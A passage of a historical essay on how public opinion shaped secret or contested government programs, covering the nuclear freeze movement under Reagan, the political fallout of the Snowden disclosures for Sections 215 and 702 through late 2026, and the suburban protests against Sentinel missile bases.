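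The campaign also lost control of its proposal. Its founders had planned to spend several years building local support before going to Congress, but sympathetic politicians introduced resolutions in February and March 1982. As Cortright explains, activists had little choice but to go along, even as amendments made the text muddled and contradictory. The resolution asked the two governments only to decide "when and how" to freeze their weapons. Legislators could vote for it to please the freeze's supporters and still vote for weapons the Pentagon wanted. A week after the House passed it, Congress authorized money for the MX missile.

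### The White House campaign against the freeze

Until the end of 1981, Reagan's staff worried more about protesters in Europe than about those at home, but the resolutions in Congress changed that. Robert McFarlane, then the deputy national security adviser, chaired a group with members from the CIA, the Defense Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the State Department and the US Information Agency. In an interview that Wittner quotes in Boston Review, McFarlane recalled telling everyone in the room and all their deputies to make at least four public appearances within thirty days, covering colleges, civic groups, talk shows and drive-time radio. The effort lasted until about late spring 1983. At the time, the administration denied that it was campaigning against the referendums.

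Staff memos show that officials took the movement seriously. William Clark, the national security adviser, wrote in April 1982 that the freeze "may be the most important national security opportunity and challenge" of the administration. Red Cavaney, who worked on relations with outside groups, thought it would be "exceedingly difficult" to neutralize the movement completely and advised against mocking its supporters. James Cicconi, an aide to the chief of staff, wanted the administration to adopt the word "freeze" to win over part of the movement. Santese finds that McFarlane's group aimed to reassure worried people before they became activists.

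Reagan's public statements soon reflected this strategy. On 17 April 1982 he declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". On 9 May, in a speech at Eureka College in Illinois, he proposed talks on reducing long-range nuclear weapons. Santese traces the speech to recommendations from the group's first meeting. She thinks public pressure partly forced Reagan to announce the proposal before finishing the military build-up he believed should come first. But the terms were hard for the Soviet Union to accept, because they required cuts in land-based missiles, where it was ahead. Many observers thought the proposal was meant to stall. Public pressure had brought the administration into talks sooner, but had not yet made it want an agreement much.

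Reagan also attacked the movement directly, telling reporters on 11 November 1982 that "foreign agents" had helped to instigate it. He relied on two *Reader's Digest* articles and a report by the House Intelligence Committee. But the committee's chairman said that FBI and CIA officials had reported no evidence that the Soviets directed or manipulated the movement, and an FBI report released the following March confirmed this. The Kremlin hoped to benefit from the protests, especially in Europe, but it did not run the American campaign.

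Other officials tried to split the movement's religious supporters. The Catholic bishops were criticizing the arms race just as the Republicans were losing Catholic voters. An anonymous memo circulated in the White House in December 1982 recommended using "THE ABORTION ISSUE" to take the initiative from the bishops, who were divided over whether abortion or the arms race mattered more.

Peterson concludes from these files that the White House was more interested in the politics of the freeze than in whether a freeze was a good policy. The memos support him, but they may give a lopsided picture. A sheet in Reagan Library's *Nuclear Freeze/Nuclear Policy (3)* (2021) shows that archivists held back three documents from April 1982 as classified, including a memo from Clark to Reagan on nuclear policy. Historians can more easily read the files of the staff who handled publicity, so the administration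 may look more preoccupied with publicity than it was.

Memos and letters can also exaggerate their authors' success. A letter of 21 March 1983 in the Reagan Library congratulates the chairman of a private Counter Freeze Committee on stopping the movement "in its tracks" in the House. The House passed the freeze resolution about six weeks later.

### A shield against missiles, and against protesters

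On 23 March 1983, a week after the House began its second debate on the freeze, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research program for a shield that would destroy Soviet missiles before they landed. He asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Critics called the idea Star Wars.

Some of Reagan's allies had recommended missile defense as an answer to the freeze. The physicist Edward Teller, who had opposed the 1963 treaty, wrote to Reagan in July 1982 that missile defense would be "a uniquely effective reply" to the freeze's supporters. The speech was timely because Congress was also due to vote on the MX in May. Santese adds that the speech used language much like the movement's, as McFarlane's group had recommended.

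But Teller's letter shows only what argument he thought would appeal to Reagan. In 1945, while still an actor, Reagan belonged to a group that wanted to abolish atomic weapons, and a shield suited that hope as well. His announcement also surprised his secretary of state, so it was hardly a routine piece of government publicity. The movement probably influenced when and how Reagan presented SDI, but it is much harder to say whether he would have started the program without the movement.

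Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) weakened the freeze campaign. Its leaders found it difficult to organize protests against a research project, which felt less real than a missile in a silo. SDI also let Reagan offer his own way to end the nuclear danger, one that did not require trusting the Soviet Union. Gallup last asked about the freeze in September 1984, and pollsters asked about SDI instead. If protest helped produce SDI, it led to a new military program that the protesters saw as another stage of the arms race.

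### Fifty missiles instead of 200

The public had a more concrete effect on the MX. The original plan was for 200 missiles, but Congress eventually paid for only 50, so the Air Force could not deploy the rest. At ten warheads per missile, this cut 1,500 warheads from the plan.

The freeze campaign deserves only part of the credit for the cut. Cortright attributes much of it to a parallel Campaign to Stop the MX, which lobbied Congress for five years and also helped defeat a plan to move the missiles around on land in Utah and Nevada. But the freeze campaign made nuclear weapons an election issue, which gave legislators a reason to listen to the lobbyists.

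Congress also used funding for the MX missile to press the administration for arms talks. According to the officials Wittner interviewed for Boston Review, senators would fund even a reduced number of missiles only if the administration firmly committed itself to disarmament. McFarlane said that the administration needed political support to get its money, and that this required "an arms control policy worthy of the name". After the 1984 election George Shultz, the secretary of state, warned Reagan that Congress would not support key weapons without "meaningful negotiations". Shultz was advising the president rather than trying to please protesters, so his warning is good evidence that the pressure was real.

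The bargain could also help the president, because a president who was negotiating could ask Congress for missiles to strengthen his position in the talks. Peterson writes that the arms build-up continued "unabated". This is too strong for the MX, but it fits most of the other programs, including the B-1 bomber and the Trident II submarine missile, which both went ahead.

### European banners and the 1987 treaty

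In December 1979 NATO decided to station American cruise and Pershing II missiles in Western Europe, starting in late 1983, while offering the Soviet Union talks on limiting such weapons. The missiles were a response to the Soviet SS-20, a medium-range missile already aimed at European cities. Huge protests followed, and European governments pressed Reagan to start the talks. Wittner reports in *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement* that Reagan's first national security adviser, Richard Allen, and his aides rejected this pressure as "blackmail", but Reagan sided with the allies.

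On 18 November 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its new missiles if the Soviet Union removed all of its own. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official behind the idea, was in no hurry for an agreement. He recalled that Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary, hesitated at first because "he was afraid that the Soviets would accept it". Thomas Graham, an arms control official, said the government had adopted the zero option because it expected the Soviets to refuse, which would let the deployment go ahead.

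Officials disagreed about whether the offer was sincere, but they agreed that it was a response to the protests. Reagan said that it "sprang out of the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe". On the evening of the announcement, a State Department official told the activist Mary Kaldor over a drink that the idea came from her movement's banners, which read "No cruise, no Pershing, no SS-20".

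Knopf found more evidence of this pressure when he interviewed 23 American officials about arms control. Seventeen of them brought up the missile talks or pressure from Europe without being asked. He argues that European protests affected Washington both by making allied governments nervous and by directly strengthening some officials' positions in the administration's internal debates.

For several years the protesters seemed to have lost. In the summer of 1982 the Reagan administration rejected a compromise that its negotiator had worked out with his Soviet counterpart. In March 1983 Reagan offered to let both sides keep some missiles for the time being, but this produced no agreement either. The first American missiles arrived in Europe that autumn.

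Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader in March 1985, had refused a separate agreement on these missiles unless the United States also accepted limits on SDI. In February 1987 he dropped that condition and told the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's inner circle, that this would be "our response to the state of public opinion around the world". His offer was now close to what Reagan had proposed in 1981, and Shultz thought it would be "political dynamite" for the United States to back out.

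The two leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987, eight years after NATO's decision. The treaty got rid of the American missiles as well as the SS-20s. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, later wrote that she had accepted the zero option only because she hoped the Soviets would refuse it.

The treaty is the strongest example of public influence in this period, though the influence was indirect. Protest helped bring about an extreme proposal that the administration then could not easily withdraw. Without Gorbachev, the proposal would probably have remained propaganda. The protesters also failed to stop the deployment, which was their immediate goal.

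### Why did Reagan change his tone?

In March 1983 Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", but on 16 January 1984 he gave a speech about the two countries' "common interests" and said he supported a zero option for all nuclear weapons. He imagined a Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, talking about their children with an American couple, Jim and Sally, and a baffled member of his staff asked who had written it.

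Several historians attribute the change to Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons. Paul Lettow, for example, describes Reagan's presidency as a quest to abolish them. Maar objects that this account leaves out domestic politics. Reagan had held his views for decades, so they do not explain very well why he softened his tone when he did. But he also believed the United States should build up its forces before negotiating. By 1984 the build-up was well under way, so the timing fits his plan as well as it fits the protests.

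In the autumn of 1983, while protests were sweeping Western Europe, Reagan told Shultz that "if things get hotter and hotter and arms control remains an issue", perhaps he should go to see the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. The remark suggests that public concern made him want to act, but that abolition was his own idea. His advisers were horrified, so they cannot have planned it as a way to calm voters.

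The coming election also mattered. Richard Wirthlin, who drafted Reagan's re-election plan, recalled that the campaign considered fear of nuclear war "a huge vulnerability". In the summer of 1984, he and his colleagues still thought the Democratic candidate, Walter Mondale, was close enough to win. Mondale supported the freeze and lost 49 of the 50 states. Most Americans supported the freeze too, but they re-elected its leading opponent, perhaps partly because he no longer frightened them as much.

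### How much credit does the movement deserve?

Wittner makes the largest claim for the movement. In *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, he writes that the campaign, helped by disarmament groups at home and abroad, had achieved its objectives by the early 1990s, when both superpowers had stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons. But the movement had peaked about ten years earlier, and the Soviet Union had since collapsed, which gave the United States a strong reason of its own to stop. Former freeze activists did help bring about the 1992 testing moratorium, after they had switched to working to cut off funding for tests.

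In 1992, President George H. W. Bush said, "We didn't listen to the nuclear freeze crowd", and credited military strength instead. But archival records show that officials listened closely enough to organize a government-wide campaign against the movement, and that they changed Reagan's rhetoric and the timing of his proposals because of it. Whether military strength deserves the credit is harder to settle, although Gorbachev and some of his colleagues later denied that American military power had intimidated them.

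The Wilson Center's *Confronting the Bomb* records a more moderate view from two former officials. The historian David Patterson, who had edited the government's published diplomatic records, called the movement one of several important influences. Stan Riveles, a retired arms control negotiator, said that he and his colleagues responded to it daily. But he thought Wittner underestimated how much freedom officials had and how well they could influence public opinion.

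The movement's decline is another reason for caution. Peterson argues that it had lost its force before the 1984 campaign and failed to influence policy in Reagan's second term, when most of the agreements came. Maar blames the decline on SDI, lukewarm Democratic allies, and the Soviet destruction of a Korean airliner in September 1983, which made a deal with Moscow look less attractive. Cortright thinks accounts of the decline exaggerate it, since some peace groups were still gaining members after the election. Several people who wrote about the movement had also taken part in it, as Peterson points out, and may overestimate its success.

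Even if Peterson is right about the movement's decline, it could still have influenced Reagan's second term. Congress kept demanding talks in return for weapons money, and the zero option was still on offer when Gorbachev accepted it. Neither depended on large protests in 1987. A weak economy had also given the movement some of its early influence. By January 1983, Reagan's approval rating had fallen to 35% and unemployment was above 10%, so his staff could not easily risk losing more support. A more popular president might have felt safer ignoring the same protests.

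The two governments never negotiated the comprehensive freeze that Forsberg proposed, and American nuclear testing continued throughout Reagan's presidency. His other major arms control project, a treaty to reduce long-range weapons, was still unfinished when he left office in January 1989.

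## How far did the reaction to the Snowden disclosures change surveillance?

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing classified documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), had copied and given to reporters. Two of the programs the documents revealed caused most of the argument in the United States. In one, the NSA collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk under Section 215 of the 2001 Patriot Act. In the other, it used Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) to collect foreigners' calls and emails, including those with Americans, with the help of American companies.

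Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records two years after the disclosures. Section 702 collection has grown since 2013, and it continued even after the law behind it lapsed in June 2026. The same leak exposed both programs to the same voters, so comparing them helps to separate the effect of public opinion from other causes.

### The story that waited a year

Both programs grew out of a secret order that President George W. Bush issued on 4 October 2001. It authorized the NSA to intercept international calls and emails without a warrant when it suspected one party of links to terrorism. The agency also began collecting phone and internet records in bulk. Since 1978 FISA had required officials to get approval from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court before tapping communications inside the country. Bush's lawyers argued that a wartime president could bypass this requirement.

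A few members of Congress were briefed on the program but could not discuss it with anyone. In July 2003 one of them, Senator Jay Rockefeller, told Vice President Dick Cheney in a handwritten letter that he could not evaluate the program without staff or lawyers. The briefing had reminded him of Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon data-mining project that Congress defunded that autumn. Rockefeller kept a sealed copy of the letter, and the program continued.

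Officials inside the Justice Department had more effect. In March 2004 James Comey, the acting attorney general, refused to certify that the program was legal. Bush renewed it anyway, but changed it when Comey, the director of the FBI and several others prepared to resign. In his memoir *Decision Points* (2010), Bush recalled fearing that mass resignations would expose the program in the press. Latent opinion therefore had some influence, but only because officials were ready to resign over the program's legality. The NSA stopped collecting internet records in bulk for a few months, then resumed in July with the surveillance court's approval.

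James Risen and Eric Lichtblau of the *New York Times* learned of the warrantless wiretaps before the November 2004 election. Officials told the paper that publishing would help terrorists, and its executive editor, Bill Keller, held the story. Voters re-elected Bush, and the *Times* printed the story on 16 December 2005, when Risen was about to reveal the program in a book. Voters might well have re-elected Bush even if they had known of the wiretaps, since a *Washington Post*–ABC poll in January 2006 found that 51% considered such wiretapping acceptable and 47% did not.

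Congress responded by making much of the program legal. Section 702 of the FISA Amendments Act of July 2008 let the NSA collect foreigners' communications inside the United States without a warrant for each person. The act also protected phone companies from lawsuits over their earlier help. It added limits, including yearly review by the surveillance court, but opponents failed to get the wiretaps stopped.

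Bulk collection of phone records survived too. The surveillance court approved it under Section 215 in May 2006. That same month, *USA Today* reported that the NSA was building a huge database of Americans' call records. The government did not confirm the report, and some of the companies disputed it. The public had heard of the program, but nobody outside it could prove what it was.

### What the documents proved

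On 5 June 2013 the *Guardian* published a secret court order that told a Verizon subsidiary to hand over all its customers' call records every day. The records listed phone numbers, times and durations, but not what anyone said. The order was based on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the government demand business records relevant to an investigation. The surveillance court had accepted that nearly all phone records were relevant, because analysts might need any of them to trace a suspect's contacts.

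An analyst would start from a suspect's number, find every number it had been in contact with, and repeat this twice more for the numbers found. If each phone had contacted 100 others, three steps would reach a million phones. Three months before the leak, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir" and added that it did not do so wittingly. Wyden knew the answer was wrong but could not say so in public.

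Under Section 702, by contrast, the surveillance court approves the government's procedures for up to a year, and officials then choose the targets themselves (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026). The targets must be foreigners whom officials reasonably believe to be abroad. The government can require email providers to turn over a target's messages. It can also compel phone and internet companies to give it access to the internet's backbone cables (Grayer, *FISA*, 2026). If a target writes to someone in Ohio, the message goes into the same collection, and the FBI can later search for the Ohioan's name without a warrant.

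The leak also gave opponents evidence they needed to challenge surveillance in court. In February 2013 the Supreme Court had thrown out a challenge to Section 702 by five votes to four, because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had intercepted their communications. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) could show that its phone records had been collected, because it was a customer of the Verizon subsidiary named in the published order. It sued within a week of the leak.

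### Polls that depended on the question

In a Pew Research Center and *Washington Post* poll from the first days of the leak, 56% of Americans said tracking millions of phone records was an acceptable way to investigate terrorism, and 41% said it was unacceptable. A few days later, Gallup found that 53% disapproved of the government's surveillance programs and 37% approved. Both questions mentioned investigating terrorism, but Pew asked whether the tracking was acceptable, while Gallup asked whether people approved of the programs.

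Pew then tested the effect of wording by describing the same surveillance differently to different people. Support was 12 percentage points higher when the description mentioned court approval, and nine points higher when it mentioned terrorism. Opponents outnumbered supporters under every version. Officials could therefore raise support by choosing their words, but probably not enough to win a majority.

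Public opinion shifted toward civil liberties after the leak but later shifted back. In 2010, a Pew poll found that far more Americans worried about too little protection from terrorism than about too many limits on civil liberties. In July 2013, 47% said anti-terrorism policies had gone too far in restricting liberties, and 35% said they had not gone far enough to protect the country. By September 2014, after the Islamic State had seized much of Iraq and killed American hostages, 50% said the policies had not gone far enough and 35% said they had gone too far.

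### From a lost vote to a law

Congress first voted on a response to the disclosures on 24 July 2013, seven weeks after the *Guardian*'s story. Justin Amash, a Michigan Republican, had proposed amending a defense spending bill to cut off money for bulk collection of phone records. The White House publicly opposed the amendment, and General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, went to the Capitol to argue against it. The House rejected it by 217 votes to 205, with 94 Republicans and 111 Democrats voting for it against the wishes of both parties' House leaders. The amendment would have passed the House if seven members had switched sides, although the Senate would probably have stopped it.

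President Obama had known about the phone program since he took office and had let it continue. After the leak, he appointed a group of outside advisers, who reported in December 2013 that the program had not been essential to preventing attacks. In January 2014, three of the five members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews anti-terrorism programs, concluded that Section 215 did not authorize the program and that the government should end it. The board, which had access to classified files, found no case in which the program had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States.

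On 17 January 2014, a few days before the board published its report, Obama announced that analysts would need a judge's approval to search the phone records, except in emergencies. They could also follow a suspect's contacts for only two steps instead of three. The reaction lag from the leak to these limits was about seven and a half months, or much longer if counted from *USA Today*'s unconfirmed report. Because Obama had left the program alone for five years, the leak and the reaction to it clearly changed his policy.

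Congress took longer to act. In May 2014 the House passed a bill to end bulk collection, but that November supporters fell two votes short of the 60 they needed to advance a similar bill in the Senate. Mitch McConnell, then the Senate Republican leader, argued that the threat from the Islamic State made it a bad time to weaken surveillance.

Section 215 was due to expire on 1 June 2015, which strengthened the reformers' position because supporters of the program would have to pass a bill to keep it, not just block one. On 7 May a federal appeals court in New York ruled, in a suit brought by the ACLU, that Section 215 had never authorized bulk collection. The judges did not order an immediate halt, partly because Congress was already debating the law. Six days later the House passed the USA FREEDOM Act by 338 votes to 88.

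McConnell still wanted to renew Section 215 unchanged, and the Senate missed the deadline. On 2 June it gave in and passed the House's bill by 67 votes to 32, and Obama signed it that day. Polls had by then moved back towards security, so new public anger cannot explain the timing. But the anger of 2013 had helped to build a bipartisan group of legislators who refused a simple renewal, and they were still in Congress when the law expired.

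### Fewer targets, hundreds of millions of records

The USA FREEDOM Act left phone records with the phone companies. From late November 2015, the NSA had to name a specific phone number or similar identifier, convince the surveillance court that the identifier was linked to terrorism, and ask the companies for records up to two steps away from it. The government also had to publish yearly counts, which show that the new program was still large.

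| Year | Targets | Call records the NSA received |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 42 | 151 million |
| 2017 | 40 | 534 million |
| 2018 | 11 | 434 million |

Many of these records were duplicates, because two companies may report the same call. One target's contacts can also have thousands of contacts, and each call between any of them makes another record. The counts are therefore poor evidence of how many people the NSA was watching. Still, the reform did not reduce collection to the records of a few suspects.

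In June 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting all the call records it had received under the new system since 2015, because companies had sent some that it had no right to hold. It shut the program down in early 2019. The oversight board later found that the program had cost about $100 million over four years and given the FBI unique information only twice. One of those leads resulted in an investigation, and the other came to nothing.

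The Trump administration nevertheless asked Congress in August 2019 to renew the authority permanently in case the NSA wanted it again. But Section 215 expired on 15 March 2020. Both chambers passed versions of a renewal, but the House gave up after President Trump threatened a veto. He was partly motivated by anger about the FBI's earlier surveillance of one of his campaign advisers. The FBI lost a broader power to demand business records, except in investigations that had begun before the deadline.

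### Section 702 keeps growing

In July 2014 the oversight board published a second report, on Section 702. It found that the program was valuable and its core legal, but that some searches for Americans' communications came close to violating the Constitution. Unlike the phone program, Section 702 gave the NSA the content of foreigners' messages, which helped it find plots and learn how terrorist groups worked.

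Reformers therefore concentrated on the searches. In June 2014 the House voted 293 to 123 to stop agencies from spending money on warrantless searches for Americans' messages, and a year later it passed much the same amendment 255 to 174. In June 2016, four days after a gunman killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando, it rejected the amendment 222 to 198. The Senate had never accepted it. The votes suggest that fear can quickly weaken support for a limit.

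Congress renewed Section 702 for six years in January 2018 without requiring a warrant for ordinary searches. A surveillance court opinion from April 2022, which the government released a year later, reported more than 278,000 improper FBI searches, according to Locke Step's *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*. The FBI had looked up people arrested at racial justice protests, suspects in the attack on the Capitol, and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign.

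When the law came up for renewal again in April 2024, an amendment requiring a warrant for these searches failed in the House on a tie vote, 212 to 212. Congress renewed Section 702 for two years with other new rules. The act contains more than 50 reforms, according to a fact sheet from the House Intelligence Committee Democrats. But it let the government demand help from many more kinds of companies, and Goitein (2026), a critic of the program at the Brennan Center for Justice, testified that this had vastly expanded the program's potential reach.

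The Section 702 program has grown while the FBI has reported fewer searches for Americans' data. The government estimated about 89,000 targets in 2013 and nearly 350,000 in 2025. anoni.net's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that the FBI's count of searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. Publicity, court criticism and internal rules may all have contributed to the fall, since much of it came before the 2024 act. The fall is also less certain than it looks, because of a court ruling that the public has not been allowed to read.

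### A law expires and the collection continues

The surveillance court approved another year of Section 702 collection on 17 March 2026 but objected to some of the filters that analysts used, according to press reports summarized in IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. A filter could narrow a large set of messages to those of one American. The court reportedly treated this as a search of that person, so analysts should have obtained approval, written down a reason and kept a record. If they did not, the FBI's counts may have missed many searches. An audit that finds nearly 99% compliance among logged searches could miss them too.

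The Justice Department appealed, and the opinion stayed secret while Congress debated the program. In April Wyden blocked quick passage of a short extension until the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee agreed to ask for the opinion's release, according to CyberScoop's *Congress kicks the can down the road on surveillance law (again)* (2026). They sent a letter requesting it, but the government released nothing. The law gave officials until 13 September to publish the opinion or a summary of it. Officials missed that deadline, and neither the opinion nor an official summary was public by early December.

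Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. Republican opponents of a simple renewal had already helped defeat longer extensions, so Congress passed a ten-day extension and then a 45-day one. Between the two, the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191. The bill required written reasons for each search and set prison terms for deliberate misuse, but it did not require a warrant. KIOS's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026) notes that the Speaker had also attached an unrelated ban on a government digital currency to win votes. On 5 June the Senate declined to take up the bill.

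On 11 June the House voted 218 to 198 against extending the law for a further three weeks, and it lapsed the next day. The main reason was Democrats' objection to Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, as acting director of national intelligence, rather than public anger about surveillance. The Los Angeles Times' *House vote to extend FISA spy tool fails and it could lapse* (2026) reports that Democrats feared Pulte would search government databases for material on the president's enemies. The 19 Republicans who voted no wanted protections for Americans' privacy, but they could not have stopped the extension without the Democrats.

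The lapse did not stop the collection. The 2008 act lets the government keep using an existing court approval until it expires, and the current one expires on 17 March 2027. According to the Congressional Research Service, companies must still comply, and the court can hold them in contempt if they refuse. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, Jay Clayton, who took over from Pulte in July, testified in November that the lapse had caused no substantial decline in the number of foreign communications collected. He still wanted a quick renewal because companies might stop complying.

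The dispute continued after Pulte was replaced. Trump had said in June that he would oppose any renewal without his elections bill attached. Then the Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, and the timing of a vote became as important as the wording of the renewal. Jim Himes, the Democrat in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, wants to renew the law before the new Congress meets in January. He has warned that "it's going to be a very different 702" if Congress waits (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*).

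Supporters hoped to add Section 702 to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. On 12 November, 27 groups asked congressional leaders not to, because members would then have to choose between the whole defense bill and a warrant rule. The groups also want to stop agencies from buying Americans' personal data from brokers. They argue that AI has made such data much cheaper to analyze, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*. Agencies could substitute these purchases for Section 702 searches, since a warrant rule for those searches would not cover them.

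By early December the defense bill was in doubt because of its cost and a dispute over the war with Iran. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reports that on 3 December the Senate's majority leader began moving a combined bill that would fund the government and might include the defense bill. Nobody had published a text showing whether the combined bill would include Section 702. Government funding was due to run out on 11 December. If Congress does not renew Section 702 and the court's approval expires in March, officials will generally need a separate court order for each target.

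The midterms may therefore change surveillance policy, but that is not strong evidence that voters wanted the change. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* suggests that the Snowden disclosures were probably the last time surveillance was a mainstream subject of national discussion. Legislators' views of Section 702 also depend on who runs the program. Some Democrats who had supported it turned against it because they did not trust the Trump administration. Trump and Kash Patel, now the director of the FBI, called for major reforms during the 2024 campaign but defended the program once they were in charge of it.

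### Why did only the phone program end?

The NSA's own doubts help explain why the phone program ended. In March 2015 the Associated Press reported that some NSA managers had proposed scrapping it before the leak, because it was expensive, missed most mobile calls and had done little to uncover plots. The proposal had not reached Alexander, and officials thought he would have rejected it. He defended the program in public after the leak. Without Snowden, the NSA might have ended the program quietly a few years later, or kept it because nobody wanted to take the blame if an attack followed.

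The leak made that choice public and much harder to postpone. Reviewers with security clearances found that the program had achieved very little. The same board reached a more favorable conclusion about Section 702, which officials credit with more than 60% of the items in the president's daily intelligence briefing, though an agency's claim about its own program deserves some suspicion. The contrast suggests that the public had the most influence where the agency had the least to lose.

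The phone program was also easier to oppose because it deliberately collected Americans' records. Section 702 targets foreigners, who cannot vote in American elections. Most reformers accept that targeting, and the warrant they want would protect only Americans. Even if they win the vote they tied in 2024, the NSA could collect as many foreign messages as before.

The courts mattered more for phone records than for Section 702. The 2015 ruling made it hard for Congress to renew Section 215 unchanged, and the ACLU could bring the case only because of the leaked order. Challenges to Section 702 have mostly come from criminal defendants. In one such case, a judge in Brooklyn ruled that FBI searches for an American resident's messages had violated the Constitution, but she let the government use the evidence. The surveillance court has criticized the program many times but has approved it again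 each year.

Foreign customers and governments had influence that foreign voters lacked. In October 2015 the European Union's highest court struck down the agreement under which thousands of companies moved Europeans' personal data to the United States. It struck down the replacement in July 2020, this time criticizing Section 702 in detail. To secure a third agreement, President Biden signed an executive order in October 2022 that limited American surveillance to what was necessary and proportionate and created a special court to hear complaints from abroad. The order is binding, but a president can revoke it and the special court's work is largely secret.

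American companies worried about losing business too. In October 2013 the *Washington Post* reported that the NSA and its British partner were tapping the private links between Google's and Yahoo's data centers overseas. Both companies then encrypted those links. In September 2014 Apple released phone software designed so that Apple could not unlock customers' phones for the police. By April 2016 WhatsApp had turned on end-to-end encryption for about a billion users, so that only the sender and recipient could read a message.

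Clapper said that month that the Snowden disclosures had sped up the spread of commercial encryption by about seven years. He disliked the result, and he may have exaggerated the effect to argue for new powers. But companies had adopted this encryption without waiting for Congress, and it protected foreigners as well as Americans. It did more for the privacy of a message between two people in Brazil than any vote in Congress after 2013.

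Encryption only partly protects data from surveillance under Section 702. A company that receives a demand can still hand over emails, photos and backups if it holds the keys, as anoni.net explains. End-to-end encryption hides the content of a message, but the provider may still know who contacted whom and when. Agencies can also break into the device. When Apple refused to help the FBI unlock an attacker's phone in 2016, the FBI paid someone else to do it.

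## Are these four cases typical?

The Manhattan Project, nuclear testing, the freeze movement and the Snowden disclosures are all famous, which makes them a poor sample of secret programs. Historians mostly write about programs that became public and caused controversy, since a program that stayed hidden for thirty years leaves much less to write about. The public also has the best chance of changing the programs that become public and controversial, so these four cases may overstate its influence.

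The four cases may also understate public influence. Latent public opinion may lead officials to abandon an idea in a conversation that nobody records. No program follows, so no historian looks for the reason.

Suppose a government plans 100 secret programs. It completes 70 in secret and quietly drops 10 because it fears bad publicity. The other 20 become public, and protest changes 8 of them. Someone relying on newspapers would conclude that the public influenced 8 of 20 programs, or 40%. With the quiet cancellations included, the true figure would be 18 of 100, or 18%. If officials had instead quietly dropped 50 programs and completed only 30 in secret, the true figure would be 58%, but the newspaper coverage would be the same.

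More cases can't solve this problem, because they come from the same incomplete record. But less famous programs, including some that stayed secret, can show whether the four main cases leave anything out.

### Missiles in the suburbs

In September 1967 the American government announced Sentinel, an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system that would use nuclear-armed missiles to shoot down a small Chinese missile attack. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, had resisted missile defense for years. According to *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard* (Spinardi, 2010), President Johnson overruled McNamara partly because he feared that Republicans would accuse him during the 1968 election of allowing an "ABM gap".

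Eight of the first ten areas the army considered for Sentinel bases were near large cities. *Stopping Sentinel* (2019), a chapter that the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel first published in the 1970s, points out that the main interceptor had a range of about 400 miles and so did not need to be close to them. City sites made sense mainly if the Pentagon wanted to expand Sentinel later into a defense against the Soviet Union.

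Sentinel was a shallow secret, in that Congress had voted for it but the army kept some details classified. In the autumn of 1968 John Erskine, a physicist at the Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, read in his local paper that the missiles might be coming to the western suburbs. He and his colleagues studied the published material for two weeks and then went to the press. A colonel refused "for security reasons" to say how far from Chicago the base could be and still work. The physicists told reporters that anyone could calculate the distance from the missile's advertised range.

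On 3 December nearly 400 people came to a meeting in the suburb of Westchester, and all but about 25 opposed the site. The army had declined to send a speaker because information about the sites was classified. It then chose a site north of the city, where a general assured residents that an accidental nuclear explosion could not happen. Physicists in the audience handed out maps showing the sixty square miles that one warhead would destroy. Soon afterwards more than 2,000 people attended a meeting in Reading, Massachusetts, and a senator from Illinois was receiving up to 1,000 letters a week.

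Melvin Laird, President Nixon's defense secretary, halted the program on 6 February 1969. Spinardi reports that Henry Kissinger later wrote that Laird did this "to pull the teeth of public criticism". On 14 March, four months after the story broke in Chicago, Nixon moved the bases away from the cities and renamed the system Safeguard. Its main official purpose was now to protect American missiles in their silos, though the National Security Archive describes its missions as essentially the same as Sentinel's.

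Moving the bases was a victory for the suburbs, but many of the scientists didn't feel they had won. They opposed missile defense anywhere because they thought it would speed up the arms race, and the move might make the system easier to build. *Stopping Sentinel* says the public had been largely silent about nuclear weapons for 25 years, until some were about to be placed near people's homes. This is too harsh, given the protests against fallout, though those were also about a danger close to home.

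The argument continued because the protests had made missile defense a national issue. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on Safeguard, and the vice president broke the tie. Congress then refused to pay for most of the planned bases. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting each to two sites. Laird said he accepted this limit partly because he no longer expected Congress to fund the full system. The United States finished one site, in North Dakota, and Congress voted to close it almost as soon as it began operating in 1975.

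The system's technical weakness also helps explain this ending. In April 1970 Safeguard's main contractor told the White House that the system would contribute very little to defense. But Nixon's advisers had known about its limits a year earlier and went ahead, so technical weakness alone was not enough to stop it.

### A warhead that Europe did not want

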